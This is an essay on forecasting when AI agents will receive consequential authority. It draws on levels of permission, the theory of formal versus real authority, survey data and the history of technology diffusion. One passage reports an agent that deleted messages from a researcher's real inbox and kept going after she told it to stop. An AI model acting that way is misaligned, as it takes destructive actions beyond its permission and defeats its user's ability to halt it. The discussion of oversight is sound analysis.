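# Forecasting when AI agents will get real authority from the adoption lags of earlier technologies

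## What it means for an AI agent to have authority

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in software or in the world over several steps, instead of only answering a question. Agents write and run code, sort email, book travel and move money. Their permissions determine how much of this they do without asking anyone. A permission is a right, granted by a person, a firm or a law, to take a given kind of action, and an agent's authority is the set of permissions it holds. Agents can already do many things that their owners do not let them do alone, and forecasters want to know how long that gap will last. One kind of evidence is how long earlier technologies took to be adopted. Electric motors, business computers, industrial robots and algorithmic trading all worked for years before most of their eventual users relied on them. To apply those delays to AI agents, forecasters first need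 to specify which permissions they expect agents to receive.

### Four levels of permission

A wholesaler that receives a few hundred supplier invoices a week could give an AI agent different amounts of authority over them. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and tells a clerk which ones look wrong, and the clerk makes every payment. The firm could also let the agent draft payments in the banking software for the clerk to release. With more authority, the agent could pay any invoice under $500 from an existing supplier, and the clerk would review the week's payments on Friday. Or it could pay whatever it finds to be due, and nobody would check unless a supplier complained.

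| Level of permission | What the invoice agent may do | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice only | Read invoices and flag problems | A clerk makes every payment |
| 2. Action after approval | Draft a payment | A clerk releases each payment |
| 3. Action within set limits, reviewed afterwards | Pay known suppliers up to $500 | A clerk checks the week's payments on Friday |
| 4. Action without review | Pay anything | Nobody checks as a matter of course |

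Each level of authority applies to a kind of action, so one agent usually holds several levels at once. The wholesaler may let its agent pay small invoices on its own, require a signature for large ones, and allow it only to flag a supplier's request to change bank details, which is a common route for fraud. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, also describes an organisation assigning the right to propose, execute, approve or stop separately for each kind of action.

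Engineers graded automation in a similar way long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. This split explains how the wholesaler's invoice agent can do nearly all the work with almost no authority, since it reads and compares the invoices but the wholesaler still makes the payments.

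*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has the scale most similar to the four levels. It names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A weak agent that runs calculations all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable one that has to consult its user before every step. The paper also separates autonomy from agency, which is roughly the range of things an agent's tools let it do. A permission sets both, since it specifies the action and who reviews it. The two scales do not match exactly. An agent contacts its "approver" only when it gets stuck or needs sign-off on something important, so a single product at that level takes some actions after approval and others that nobody approves. The three lowest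 roles differ mainly in who plans the work, which matters to a product designer and much less to someone asking who can move the firm's money.

### Which permissions are consequential

Forecasts about agents are only interesting for consequential permissions, meaning those whose misuse causes large or irreversible loss, or binds other people. Permission to rename files, for example, doesn't need a historical study.

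The most a firm can lose between reviews is the limit on each action multiplied by the number of actions the agent can take in that time. Software can act very often, so a low limit per action can still allow a large loss. If the wholesaler's agent can pay up to $500 per invoice and send 200 payments between one Friday and the next, the firm can lose $100,000 before the clerk looks. A weekly cap on total payments therefore limits losses better than a cap on each payment.

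Whether an action can be undone depends as much on the system around it as on the action itself. A deleted file is lost on a machine without backups but can be restored in a minute on one that has them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the requests that coding agents put to them. One interviewee preferred to carry out justified deletions personally, but also relied on backups and on Git, a system that stores earlier versions of a project, to recover from mistakes. A firm can thus turn a consequential permission into an ordinary one by spending money on recovery. This works less well for payments, because a fraudster will not return the money, even though an honest supplier would return a duplicate transfer.

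Losses count even when people outside the firm bear them. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may save money while the patient pays the bill. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) classifies the tools that agents use partly by whether they touch only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. It also separates the type of action from the sensitivity of the data, since merely reading a bank record exposes private information. By that reasoning, even an agent that only advises can hold a consequential permission if it reads the payroll.

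Sorting actions by consequence is difficult. Yan had a language model label tools from their descriptions, then simulated a ban on each category of action. The labels let through 14% of the tools that the ban should have stopped. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about agents that must recognise when an action is serious enough to need a signature. A company that wants a firm boundary still has to specify amounts, accounts and recipients.

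### Formal and real authority

The four levels describe rights to decide, but someone can hold such a right without controlling the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a human subordinate investigates possible projects and proposes one to a boss, who may also investigate. If the boss learns enough, she picks the project she likes best. If she learns nothing, it makes sense for her to accept his proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without any formal authority.

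Some algebra makes the point sharper. Let *E* be the probability that the boss informs herself and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. Let *B* be the value to her of her best project, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of *B* she can expect from the project he prefers. If she keeps the right to decide, she expects, before the cost of her own effort,

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

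If she gives the right away, she expects

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

If the boss never looks, *E* is zero and both expressions become *e*α*B*. In the model, the subordinate also works equally hard in both cases, so the boss gets exactly what she would get by handing over the decision.

The wholesaler's clerk can end up in the same position. If the clerk releases every drafted payment without opening the invoice, the agent has formal approval but acts without review. The clerk can still refuse a payment, but the agent now controls which payments leave the bank.

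This can happen without anyone being lazy. In the model, a full investigation is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to the boss, so she gains less from checking a better agent. If the agent's proposals deliver 99% of the best outcome on average, checking a $1,000 decision gains about $10, and the check may cost more than that. Aghion and Tirole add that a boss checks less when she has more subordinates and when decisions are urgent, and an agent that sends a hundred requests an hour creates both conditions.

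Two assumptions of the model fit AI agents badly. First, it assumes that even a proposal the boss would not have chosen leaves her no worse off than doing nothing. Paying a forger does leave her worse off, so checking invoices is worth more than the $10 figure implies. Second, it treats a subordinate's extra initiative as the main gain from delegation, since people work harder on a decision when nobody can overrule them. Software doesn't need that incentive, and the firm mostly saves the clerk's time.

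A person can sign off on a decision that software has largely made. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. One medical director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Over two months the doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about a hundred hours in total. Cigna called the story "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, and said that the resulting lawsuits misunderstood how the process works. A judge later let part of a class action go ahead without ruling on the merits, Courthouse News reported. The software was a matching program, far simpler than an AI agent. If ProPublica's account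 is right, the doctors held the formal authority and the program had most of the real authority. Some lenders no longer have staff sign off on decisions. In the interviews behind *From Tool to Agent* (2026), automated underwriting systems approved or denied applications, and staff passed the results on to customers.

Control can also shift to an AI system before anyone approves a decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole to AI systems that support managers and concludes that a system that draws up the list of options can gain real authority while managers keep the final say. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* sets a useful minimum standard for meaningful approval, which is that the person must be able to inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and overrule the system in practice. Approval by a clerk who sees only a supplier's name and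 an amount doesn't meet that standard, however attentive the clerk is.

Sometimes the limits on an agent's permission exist only in words. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and carry on when she told it to stop. Nothing in the software enforced her condition that it get approval first.

Aghion and Tirole call review after the fact "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without asking, and the boss can step in later at some cost. She does so only when the loss exceeds that cost, so small errors stand. If an action can't be undone, a later review may persuade the firm to withdraw the permission, but it won't recover the money. Action within limits is therefore a distinct level of authority only where actions can be reversed or the limits keep the loss small.

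Aghion and Tirole suggest that an outsider could measure real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with a correction for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. For AI agents the count is also ambiguous, because a supervisor who refuses nothing may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading its requests. Planting requests that should be refused distinguishes the two cases. Yan did roughly this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action still let through 40.3% of those seven. Some of these approvals look deliberate, since 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third also let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete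 an old work timesheet.

The theory also suggests an order in which AI agents will get permissions. Bosses delegate first where little is at stake for them and where they trust the subordinate's choices. Aghion and Tirole point out that companies commonly leave purchasing and short-term investment to their divisions but keep advertising and union bargaining at headquarters, because the latter decisions affect the rest of the firm. By the same logic, consequential permissions for AI agents should come late.

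### Three dates that forecasts confuse

"When will agents pay the bills?" can mean several things. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" and define four terms that help separate these meanings. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is making products from them. Adoption is a decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process by which adoption rises.

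Three dates matter for a permission: when an agent can do the task, when someone first lets it, and when letting it is routine. A test can show when an agent is able to do the task, and a single firm's announcement can show when the permission was first granted, but only a count across many firms can show that it has become routine. Forecasters go wrong when they treat evidence for one date as evidence for another. The essay by Narayanan and Kapoor gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but this is a forecast of ability at exams and is of little use to someone planning for AI lawyers or AI accountants.

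The date when an agent becomes able to do a task depends on how reliably it must do it. Many benchmarks count an agent as able if it succeeds half the time, but no firm would let that agent pay suppliers. The date therefore needs a stated reliability, such as at most one wrong payment in ten thousand. For most tasks, agents reach that level well after the first successful demonstration.

Permission does not simply follow ability, either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a "deployment overhang", in which models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Part of the evidence is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by the company's coding agent grew smoothly across model releases over several months. If ability alone set the pace, each new model should have produced a jump. Anthropic's possible explanations include growing trust among heavy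 users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements, but the data do not show how much each contributed. Permission can even come before ability, as when an owner gives an agent a bank login before it is reliable enough to have one.

### A question that can be scored

A forecast is worth having if someone can later mark it right or wrong. For permissions the scorable form is: by what date does a given share of organisations grant a given level for a given action? Filled in for the invoice agent, it might read:

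> By what date will half of US companies with more than 250 employees let an AI agent pay supplier invoices of up to $10,000 without prior approval?

The answer depends on how each blank is filled. Reaching half of all such companies is much harder than reaching half of those that already use agents, and a limit of $10,000 will come later than one of $500. The same question covers the first grant of authority if the share is set at one company, and routine grants if the forecaster names a larger share beforehand. Because a firm can withdraw a permission in an afternoon, the count should include only companies that have it in place on the date of the count, not all those that once tried it. It should also be based on payment settings and written policies, since managers may not know what their software allows.

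Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters who want unambiguous outcomes tend to pick narrow ones that mean little. That risk is smaller here, because the permission is the practical event that people care about. But the question doesn't measure real authority. If a company's clerks released every payment unread, the company would count as withholding the permission until it changed its settings, even though the agent had long been in control. To detect this, forecasters would also need to measure the share of planted false invoices that clerks stop in companies that still require approval.

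## How much authority agents have now

Most figures on AI at work count how many firms or people use it, but a firm can use AI every day without letting it decide anything. There is less evidence about what agents are allowed to do, and it comes from people who build agents, the logs of one company's coding agent, and surveys of managers. Companies that sell AI tools or security software ran or sponsored several of those surveys.

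### What official surveys count

The US Census Bureau has the largest sample. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses, asking each one every 12 weeks about matters such as revenue and hiring. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau added detailed questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of roughly 10%, and that 18% of firms used AI in some business function. With so many answers, the sampling error on the 18% is only a fraction of a percentage point. The larger worry is that the firms that replied may differ from those that didn't. But most of the questionnaire is about ordinary business conditions, so enthusiasm about AI probably had little effect on which firms replied.

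The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, because large firms use AI more. Only 0.9% of American firms have 250 or more employees, but those firms employ 56% of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025 that put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. All three can be right because they measure different things. The 18% is the Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms that use AI. The 41% is the share of workers who said they use generative AI in their jobs. The 78% comes from a survey of executives and is the share of the workforce at firms that use any AI, including workers who never use it.

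The wording of the survey question affects measured adoption as much as weighting does. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Few firms had changed how they used AI. A manufacturer whose office staff wrote advertisements with a chatbot could truthfully answer no in October and yes in December. In Allen's comparison, the manufacturing share more than doubled.

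Under the new wording, the share ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reported that it had reached 25.0% by December 2026, slightly ahead of firms' plans. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a random-sample survey of employees, shows wider but mostly light use. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily.

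None of these numbers measures authority, because a firm answers yes whether a salesperson asks a chatbot for a subject line or an agent pays the firm's suppliers unsupervised. Most use seems to be advice (level 1). *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026), another Gallup survey, found that among employees who use AI, 51% use it for writing and editing, 49% for search, and only 16% to automate a process.

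The Census question closest to authority is about how AI changes tasks. Of the firms that use AI, 66% said it only augments what people do. Of those that had replaced tasks with it, 71% had replaced only a small number. But these answers don't show what an agent is allowed to do alone. If the wholesaler's agent drafts payments for the clerk to release, the wholesaler will report that AI augments the clerk's work. It might report the same if the agent paid small invoices alone and left the clerk more time for disputes.

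In spring 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The share of firms that size whose agents paid suppliers without approval must have been lower, not counting firms whose respondent didn't know what the software was doing. That exception is not trivial, since Allen notes that about one respondent in ten answered "do not know" in late 2025.

### Agents in production

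*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents about how they run them. Its best-known result, that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person steps in, comes from a much smaller sample than the size of the survey suggests. The survey received 306 responses between July and October 2025, and 86 of these described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and 60 people answered this one. The 68% is therefore about 41 systems, and even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way.

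The researchers recruited a non-random sample through a Berkeley summit on agents, an industry meetup, an online course and social media, so it leans towards builders who follow research on agents. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment and warn against reading them as fixed rates.

The number of steps also says little about permission. An agent that looks up ten records in a row has less authority than an agent that makes one bank transfer. The team's 20 interviews are more useful here, because engineers described what their agents were allowed to touch:

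- One company's agent investigates faults in its systems and writes bug reports, but cannot change anything. That is level 1.
- At another, the agent recommends a fix and engineers carry it out, which is also level 1, although the agent does most of the thinking.
- Some agents can write changes, but only inside a sandbox, a sealed copy of the system, where automatic checks run before anything reaches the real one.
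- Some teams have a second AI model score the agent's answers. People see every answer with a low score and a random sample of the rest. For the high-scoring answers this resembles level 3.

Sixteen of the 20 teams had also set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom in how it does each task but can't choose the tasks.

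These restrictions mostly cover what agents can change. Access to sensitive records can also be consequential, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential data.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Logs of what people let agents do are better evidence than survey answers. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, must approve each action, which is level 2. Anthropic's study found that newer users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, had turned approval off entirely in about 20% of their sessions, while users with around 750 sessions had done so in over 40%.

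Experience may not explain all of that. The study, published in February 2026, covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The 40% is a share of sessions, not users, so it could mean that two in five heavy users always work this way, or that most of them do so for some jobs.

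Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but many interruptions are not corrections. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the one-third share also holds for experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in about 3% of turns.

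Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, the time the agent works alone, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than that, and the figure has since fallen slightly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so the growth was confined to a tiny fraction of use.

Auto-approved sessions belong at level 3 if the user reads the changes before releasing them, and at level 4 if nobody does. Claude Code's logs don't show whether anyone read the changes, because much of the reviewing happens outside the tool. Auto-approval is also less risky in coding than in most work, since programmers can test code and restore earlier versions.

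Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the calls. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because in manual checks Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was involved, but almost never made the opposite mistake. So probably at least a quarter of the calls had nobody involved at the time, though a customer may have checked the results later.

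The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample alone. Counting by call also makes these actions look rarer, because an agent that edits 200 files adds 200 calls to the total, while an agent that makes one payment adds one. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

These records end in early 2026. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions up to April, users averaged 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Few people who use an agent that much will want to approve every command.

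### Surveys that seem to disagree

Within two weeks in October 2026, the trade press carried three survey results that look incompatible:

- Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reported that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reported that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval.
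- Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported a fall from 75% to 56% in the share of firms that let agents change production systems without human review, or are building towards it. Production systems are the live ones that customers and staff rely on.

The first two figures are compatible, because a company can hesitate about something and do it anyway, and it can let AI restart a server while refusing to let it do anything more important. If both figures described the same companies, at least 47% would have to fall into both groups. In Pogorelec's other results, 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT within two years, but they have automated only 19% of their IT operations.

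Zorz's 70% is high partly because it counts any firm that has loosened approval for anything at all. In the same survey, only about three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a production system with nobody checking. Plumb's 56% combines the 32% of firms that already allow unreviewed production changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that are still building towards it. So although their headline figures are 14 points apart, both surveys found about three in ten on roughly the same question.

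Other surveys cover different questions, and their sponsors often have a stake in the answers. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported a survey of enterprise leaders by Caylent, a cloud consultancy. Fortune (2025) covered a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services poll sponsored by the automation vendor Workato and Amazon Web Services. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the research firm Vanson Bourne's interviews with managers at large companies. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reported a survey of developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

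| Reported by | Who answered | What the answer meant | Share | Level of permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | AI now takes some actions that needed approval a year ago | 70% | 3 or 4, for at least one action |
| Plumb | VentureBeat readers and panel members at firms with autonomous agents | Some production changes need no human review, or soon won't | 56% | 3, present and planned together |
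| Pogorelec, on large companies | 3,600 managers at firms with revenue above $500 million | AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes unapproved | 54% to 59%, by type of AI | 3 and 4 together |
| Salivio | 1,100 developers and technology professionals | Agents rarely or never finish tasks without a person | 63% | Mostly 1 or 2 |
| Fortune | 603 business and technology leaders, July 2025 | They trust agents only with limited or routine tasks | 43% | None: an attitude |
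| Pogorelec, on IT operations | Companies planning their IT | They hesitate to let AI decide without approval | 77% | None: an attitude |
| Redmond Channel Partner | Enterprise leaders | They would allow unsupervised production changes under specific conditions | 98% | 3 or 4, hypothetical |

The 98% is the least informative number in the table. Anyone who can imagine a safe enough arrangement has to say yes, and only 2% said no safeguard would be enough. The 98% doesn't show when a firm will be satisfied with the safeguards it has.

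The large-company survey's question doesn't distinguish action within rules from action that nobody approves, so the wholesaler could say yes at level 3 or level 4. The survey also includes software far older than AI agents. Conversational AI and virtual agents scored 59%, and robotic process automation, which repeats fixed sequences of clicks and keystrokes, scored 56%. Permissions for such different systems should differ by more than three points, which suggests many managers were giving a general impression of their company's AI.

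Survey results also depend on who answers, and possibly on who pays for the survey. Leaders often don't see the controls that staff work under. In Salivio's account, 60% of respondents, mostly people who build and run software, said that agents are blocked from making unapproved system changes. Managers may also feel pressure to sound modern, a possibility Allen raises for surveys of executives in general, and those who run security may feel pressure to sound alarmed. The only executive quoted in Zorz's article works for Illumio, a security vendor, and argues for tighter limits on what agents may reach. The 70% could still be accurate, but a company that sells such limits has little reason to prefer a question that would produce a figure of 30%.

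Some figures are probably guesses. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. A firm would need a complete record of its agents' decisions to know this share, but only 49% of organisations in Zorz's survey could see and audit every action.

### The reversal of August 2026

Plumb's figure fell from 75% to 56% between July and August 2026. Most AI adoption figures rise from one reading to the next, so this drop is worth examining.

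Part of the fall from July to August may be noise. August had 140 respondents, and 16% of them worked at firms without autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and these were volunteers, with different people answering each month. July was also unusually high. An earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times reposted, put the share at about two-thirds, only about ten points above August.

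Plumb mentions as a possible complication that final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August. But this change should have pushed the result up, because decision-makers were more permissive than everyone else in both months. Their own figure also fell, from 88% to 61%. The share of agent-using firms that expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, which Plumb calls statistically significant. So at least among VentureBeat's readers, caution probably increased.

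The survey doesn't establish why. The cause can't be the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, because the survey came before it. Many respondents had some reason for caution, since 61% of those whose firms test agents before release had seen an agent pass the tests and then fail a customer. Firms hadn't lost interest in testing, either, as use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month.

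It is also unclear how many firms took a permission away. Both the 75% and the 56% include firms that only planned to grant the permission, so much of the drop may come from abandoned plans. A firm that withdraws a permission can keep the agent and have it draft changes for someone to approve. The firm still counts as an AI user in the Census data, and its use of AI may keep growing while its agents' authority shrinks.

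### Which actions have reached which level

Surveys that ask about particular actions are the most useful for placing agents on the four levels. Darktrace, a security company, asked security professionals how much autonomy AI has in their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks, and offered answers close to the four levels. At 13% of organisations AI only recommends actions, at 70% it acts with human approval, and at 14% it can act independently, including on some fixes. Executives put the last figure at 18%, another sign that leaders overstate what their agents may do.

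IT professionals described much more independence in Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*. In that survey, 52% reported that AI adjusts performance settings autonomously, 50% that it isolates risky devices, 47% that it restarts services, and 46% that it applies patches or fixes. Some of the gap comes from the different jobs, since a server restart is easier to undo than a botched response to an attack. Some probably comes from the form of the question, since people who would call their AI "supervised" in general may still say yes when asked whether it does one small task alone. The St. Louis Fed points out the same problem with the Census Bureau's question about AI use. Europe's survey lists eight specific technologies and finds more users than a single general question would.

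For high-severity incidents, 55% of the same IT professionals would never rely on AI without human review, and 52% would never let it report an incident to executives or stakeholders unreviewed.

| Kind of action | Usual level now | How far some have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Searching, summarising and drafting | 1 | Agents with access to confidential records |
| Editing code before release | 2, the default in Claude Code | 3 or 4, in over 40% of heavy users' sessions |
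| Restarting services, adjusting settings, patching | Split between 2 and 3 | 3 or 4, reported by about half of IT professionals |
| Responding to security alerts | 2 | 3 or 4, at about one organisation in seven |
| Changing software in production | 2 | 3 for low-risk changes, at about a third of firms that use autonomous agents |
| Handling severe incidents | 2 | Rarely beyond 2 |
| Paying suppliers | Unknown | Unknown |

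Agents have advanced furthest where mistakes are easy to reverse, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. The placements are rough. Most of the evidence can't separate level 3 from level 4, because it records whether somebody approved an action but not whether anybody reviewed it later. Most of it also comes from software and IT, whose workers were among the first to use agents and are the easiest to survey about them.

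None of these results cover payments. The closest evidence is a group of calls in Anthropic's records in which agents appeared to trade cryptocurrency with little human direction, but Anthropic can't tell whether any of the trades took place. Forecasts of when half of large US companies will let an agent pay a $10,000 invoice therefore have to start without a figure for how many already do.

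## How adoption lags are measured and projected

Nobody has counted the firms that let an AI agent pay suppliers, so forecasters have to estimate the pace from earlier technologies whose spread economists recorded. The records contain two kinds of delay. An adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its first use in a given place. A diffusion lag is the time from first use to a stated level of use, such as half of all possible users. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives examples of both in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*. Genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, while modified cotton spread to 80% of American cotton land in roughly ten years. Some firms already let agents change live software without review, so only the diffusion lag is left to forecast for that permission.

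### The logistic curve

The usual way to describe diffusion comes from a study of American corn. In the early 1930s seed producers began selling hybrid corn, a cross between unlike strains that yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, set out to explain why some parts of the country took it up much earlier and faster than others. He fitted the same S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the share of corn land under hybrids in each area:

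*P*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*b*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *P* is the share in year *t*, and three numbers fix the curve:

- *K* is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off.
- *b* is the speed. If *b* is 1, the share climbs from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in about four years. If *b* is 0.5, the climb takes eight.
- *m* is the position in time, the year in which the share reaches half of its ceiling. A larger *m* moves the whole curve later without changing its shape.

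On this curve, the ratio of the share that has already adopted to the share still to adopt before the ceiling grows by the same percentage every year. Two measurements of adoption and the ceiling are therefore enough to project the rest of the curve.

A logistic curve explained more than 90% of the variation over time in hybrid corn adoption in each of 132 farming districts (Stokey 2020, *Technology Diffusion*). Economic conditions then explained much of the difference between districts. Parts of Iowa had hybrids on 10% of their corn land by 1936, while parts of Alabama took until after 1948. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against blaming southern farmers for this delay, because breeders had to develop a separate strain for each locality and seed companies went first to the places with the most corn. Once seed was available, the speed of adoption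 depended more on the farmers. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so farmers with already high yields gained more bushels and switched faster. The ceiling on adoption also depended on profit. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30 to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were profitable only on better or irrigated land.

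A late start for AI agents could have the same cause as Alabama's. If no vendor sells an agent that works with a wholesaler's accounting software, the wholesaler will appear in the data as a slow adopter, even if it is willing to use one.

Griliches later pointed out that his curve treats time as "essentially exogenous". The equation includes the calendar year but not prices, wages or laws. Tractors show what this can miss. According to Stokey's account of work by Manuelli and Seshadri, tractors went on sale in 1910 and their quality-adjusted price fell most sharply before 1920, yet few farmers bought one in that decade. Wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s, then rose steeply until the end of the Second World War, which made a labour-saving machine much more attractive. A forecaster who extended the tractor curve in 1930 would have had no way to include that rise in wages.

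### What sets the speed

Farmers can try hybrid seed on one field, but factories usually have to buy expensive equipment before they learn whether a new method pays. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, all but one of which needed heavy new machinery. According to Stokey's summary, the time until half of the large firms in an industry had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8 years.

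Mansfield explained adoption by imitation. Firms learn from other firms that a method works, so each remaining firm becomes more likely to adopt as others do. Let *F* be the share of firms that have adopted, and suppose each remaining firm adopts in the coming year with probability *bF*. The share then grows by about *bF*(1 − *F*) a year, which gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%.

In the model, *b* depends on the innovation's profitability and on the size of the initial investment relative to an average firm's assets. Mansfield measured profitability as the payback period that an industry normally demanded divided by the payback period of the innovation. A machine that pays for itself in two years, in an industry that accepts four, scores 2. Higher profitability raised *b* and larger investments lowered it. The fit was nearly perfect, but this is less impressive because the regression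 used only twelve innovations to estimate six numbers, one for each of the four industries plus the two effects. Removing one innovation, the tin can, changed the estimates noticeably but not their signs.

Taken literally, Mansfield's model predicts that permissions for agents will spread quickly. The wholesaler can let its agent pay small invoices by changing a setting, which starts to pay back at once by saving the clerk time. But that payback calculation leaves out the money the firm may lose to wrong payments. Imitation may also work less well than it did in brewing, because companies seldom publish what their agents may do without approval, whereas a brewer could find out that a rival had started canning beer.

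Marketing researchers use the Bass model of 1969, in which each remaining buyer has a yearly probability *p* + *qF* of buying. Here *F* is the share who have already bought, *p* measures outside influence such as advertising, and *q* measures word of mouth. When *p* is zero, this is Mansfield's model. Advertising matters most at the start, when there are few users to talk to. Hall (2004) reports in *Innovation and Diffusion* that, in estimates for consumer durables, word of mouth has a much bigger effect overall than outside influence.

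Imitation is only one explanation for an S-shaped adoption curve. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a WIPO working paper (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), also describes models in which firms differ. Large or skilled firms gain enough to adopt early, and others follow when the technology becomes cheaper or better. Both explanations fit an S-shaped record of past adoption, but they lead to different forecasts for agents. If firms imitate, a few well-publicised successes could lead many others to adopt. If firms differ, publicity will do little to persuade a small wholesaler until an agent's mistakes cost it less than its clerk does.

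Hall adds that a firm's real choice is between adopting now and deciding later, rather than between adopting and not adopting. Most of the cost comes at the start and can't be recovered, so firms have a reason to wait when they are uncertain, and they rarely go back once they have paid. Withdrawing an agent's permission, by contrast, costs a firm little. Hall notes that waves of adoption followed by abandonment seem more common for business practices, such as quality circles (groups of employees who met to improve their work), than for physical products. Unlike a logistic curve, the share of firms granting a permission can fall, and it may have fallen in the August 2026 survey on production changes.

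### Adoption and intensity of use

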